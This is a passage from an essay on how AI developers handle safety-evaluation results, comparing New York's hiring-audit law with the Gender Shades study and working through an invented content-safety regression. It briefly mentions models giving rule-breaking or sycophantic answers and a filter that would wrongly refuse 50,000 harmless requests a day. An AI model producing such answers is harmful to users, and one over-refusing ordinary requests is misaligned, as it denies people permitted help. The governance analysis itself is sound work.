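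The law gave employers a reason not to publish bad results. Breaking it costs up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a bad published ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. An employer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that publishing was riskier than breaking the law, so good results were more likely to reach the public than bad ones.

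Enforcement did little to change this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same group. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

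The agency may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner who has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. But in May 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still described the law as having limited effect because employers could decide whether it applied to them.

### Why publication worked in one case and not the other

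The face-analysis companies had no say in whether the results were published. Researchers named three competitors together on the same test, so each could see that customers might compare them, and then ran the test again. In New York, by contrast, each employer decided whether the law applied to it and controlled the web page where its audit appeared. Job applicants had to search for scattered documents that trained students often could not find.

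The companies in *Gender Shades* could also fix the fault, because they had built the software. Most New York employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, which Local Law 144 does not regulate. An employer with a bad result can complain to the vendor or stop using the tool, but it usually can't change it.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. Three companies under heavy press coverage are also a small and favourable sample. Attention may fade if researchers publish a similar test every week.

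A developer that publishes a system card can retrain its model, as IBM could, but it also runs most of the tests and decides how to present them, as New York's employers largely did. Embedded evaluators such as METR make the testing more independent, as it was in *Gender Shades*, although the developer still controls their access. Publication would probably have more effect if an outside group ran the same test on several companies' models, named every company, and repeated the test a few months later.

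### Five practices from software

Software teams respond better to warnings that arrive early, as Facebook found when it moved Infer's reports into code review. AI developers already do some early testing, and Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 arrived in time for further training. Early results also make a cause easier to find, because if a score drops between two snapshots taken a week apart, developers have only a week of changes to examine. However, a code change has one author, while hundreds of people may have influenced a model. Some faults in early snapshots also disappear with ordinary training, so raising an alarm about every one may teach people to ignore the alarms.

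Developers already commonly compare each version with the one before it, most visibly in Google's Gemini model cards, but this can hide a series of small losses. A developer could add a fixed reference model and run it alongside the old and new versions, using the same prompts and grader. The developer also has to keep the old results. Gerchick and colleagues noticed New York employers replacing last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could not compare the two.

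Some companies name the people who must be told about a dangerous result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's rule that its testing team must report any model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the safeguards before making what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". The same review gave Amazon only 10% for having designated people who can advise and challenge management about risk, so naming recipients does not guarantee that they are independent. Amazon's rule also covers only critical thresholds and does not apply to ordinary scores such as sycophancy. A developer could extend it by naming one person to answer for each safety score.

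Requiring a written reply by a fixed date has fewer precedents in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European rules require developers to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with a release. It also says guidance on how to use test results in safety cases is still underdeveloped. Anthropic sets goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to grade its progress publicly, but says the goals are "not hard commitments". Neither practice requires developers to respond to each bad score, and only the European one is tied to a release.

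The state audit in New York shows how such a reply can work. The city agency fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It refused, among other things, to study why so few people complained. The comptroller's report could not force the agency to change, but the reply put its refusals on record, so the next auditor can ask about them. A reply also makes it harder to claim later that nobody saw the warning.

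When an override expires, someone must decide again whether to accept the fault. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to require overrides of an ordinary safety score to expire. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports come closest, because they require the company to reconsider its models' risks every few months. Local Law 144 is stricter on paper, because it bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. A developer could likewise accept a regression only until a stated date. If nobody checked the date, though, the exception would stay in place, like the useless suppressions that developers left in Python projects for years.

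### Should more safety scores become gates?

Supporters of gates argue that competition makes advice too easy to override. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the change as a question of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises. Amodei has since said he prefers a system that blocks models until matching safeguards exist, provided it binds every company.

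In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defended the change. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but accepted that the company had given people the impression it was binding itself to pause. He had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stand to make when its shares start trading. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had included escape clauses for cases in which competitors ignored the rules, and that he had expected voluntary commitments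 to lead to regulation. These objections apply mainly to a gate that a company controls itself, and would apply much less to one run by a regulator.

Opponents of more gates also question the quality of the tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. It admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge. The objection is strongest for long lists of scores, because if a developer gated releases on all of them, chance alone could block most releases.

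A developer can reduce such false stops by blocking a release only when the measured loss is large. On a test with 2,000 prompts and a violation rate of 5%, chance alone would almost never produce a rise of four percentage points. This gate would still miss about half the cases in which the true rate had risen by exactly four points, and a faulty grader could trigger it. The break-even rule for compiler errors applies here too.

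Another objection is that developers will train for a score that can stop a release. *Null Compliance* cites work by Campbell and Goodhart on how measurements become less reliable when people use them to make decisions, especially near a cutoff. Developers might improve their models only on the gated prompts. But the face-analysis companies may have done something similar without a gate, so publishing a score creates some of the same pressure. One partial remedy is to keep the test prompts secret, as Raji and Buolamwini did with their photographs between the two tests, and to change some of them regularly.

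The best-supported objection to gates is that they discourage developers from finding or reporting problems. GovAI describes this as one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Reaching a threshold could have triggered a pause or very expensive safeguards, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, which could have misled outsiders about the risk.

Developers can still have a reason to hide a result that cannot block a release, if publishing it could hurt them in other ways. New York's Local Law 144 had no pass mark, yet some employers paid for audits and hid them because a bad result could hurt them in court. Requiring an outside group to run the test and publish the result would address this incentive more directly, whether or not the score could block anything.

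Developers could instead keep the score advisory but block a release after a bad score until a named person has explained in writing what happened and why the company is proceeding. GitHub's option to block a merge over unresolved comments works the same way. If a noisy test produced a bad score by chance, the developer would lose some hours of work but would not have to cancel the release. People could still write empty replies, however. Google's model cards repeat nearly the same sentence about flagged answers whatever the scores, so a useful rule would have to require numbers and a specific reason.

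### An illustration: a content-safety score worsens by 4%

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a chatbot model in two weeks. Its content-safety test sends a model 2,000 prompts, and an automated grader counts the answers that break the rules. The current public model broke the rules on 100 prompts, or 5%. On Monday, the latest snapshot of the new model breaks them on 180, or 9%.

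Somebody reports that the score is "4% worse". The head of the content-safety team, who is responsible for the score, first checks whether that means 4% of the old value or four percentage points. A rise of 4% of the old value would take the violation rate from 5% to 5.2%. That would be only four more bad answers, which could easily be due to chance, and a one-line reply would be enough. The rate actually rose from 5% to 9%, which means 80% more violations. Because the rise is that large, the company's rules require a full written reply by Friday, and the release cannot go ahead without one.

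On Tuesday, the team runs the current model again with the same prompts, settings and grader it used for the new model. The current model now breaks the rules on 120 prompts, or 6%, because the developer updated the grader after the earlier test. One of the four points therefore came from the grader. The other three are too many to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points.

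On Wednesday, reviewers read all 300 flagged answers without knowing which model wrote them. At two minutes each, this takes ten hours of work.

| Result of the review | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 45 | 60 |
| Minor violation | 69 | 90 |
| Serious violation | 6 | 30 |
| All flagged answers | 120 | 180 |

Serious violations rose fivefold, from 6 of the current model's 120 flagged answers to 30 of the new model's 180. The written reply has to give the counts for both models, because saying only that most of the new model's flagged answers were false alarms or minor would be true but would leave out this increase.

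On Thursday, the team tests the snapshots it saved during training and finds that serious violations jumped after a change to the reward for helpful answers. Retraining without that change would take four weeks and delay the release by two. The team could instead add a filter that catches 22 of the 30 serious violations, but it would also block 0.5% of harmless requests. If users send 10 million harmless requests a day, the filter would wrongly refuse 50,000 of them.

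On Friday, the team leader recommends releasing the model with the filter while retraining continues. An executive who is not in charge of the launch decides. If the serious answers were mostly crude insults, the filter might be a reasonable compromise. If any encouraged suicide, a two-week delay would be much easier to justify, because the filter would still let some of those answers through.

Suppose the executive approves the release with the filter. The company publishes the table, the grader's effect on the score, and the reason for going ahead in the system card. The approval expires after 60 days. By then, the retrained model must be back to about six serious violations on the same test without the filter. Otherwise, the company must return to the old model or publish a new approval with the executive's name and reasons, even if everyone who worked on the first approval has moved to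 another project.
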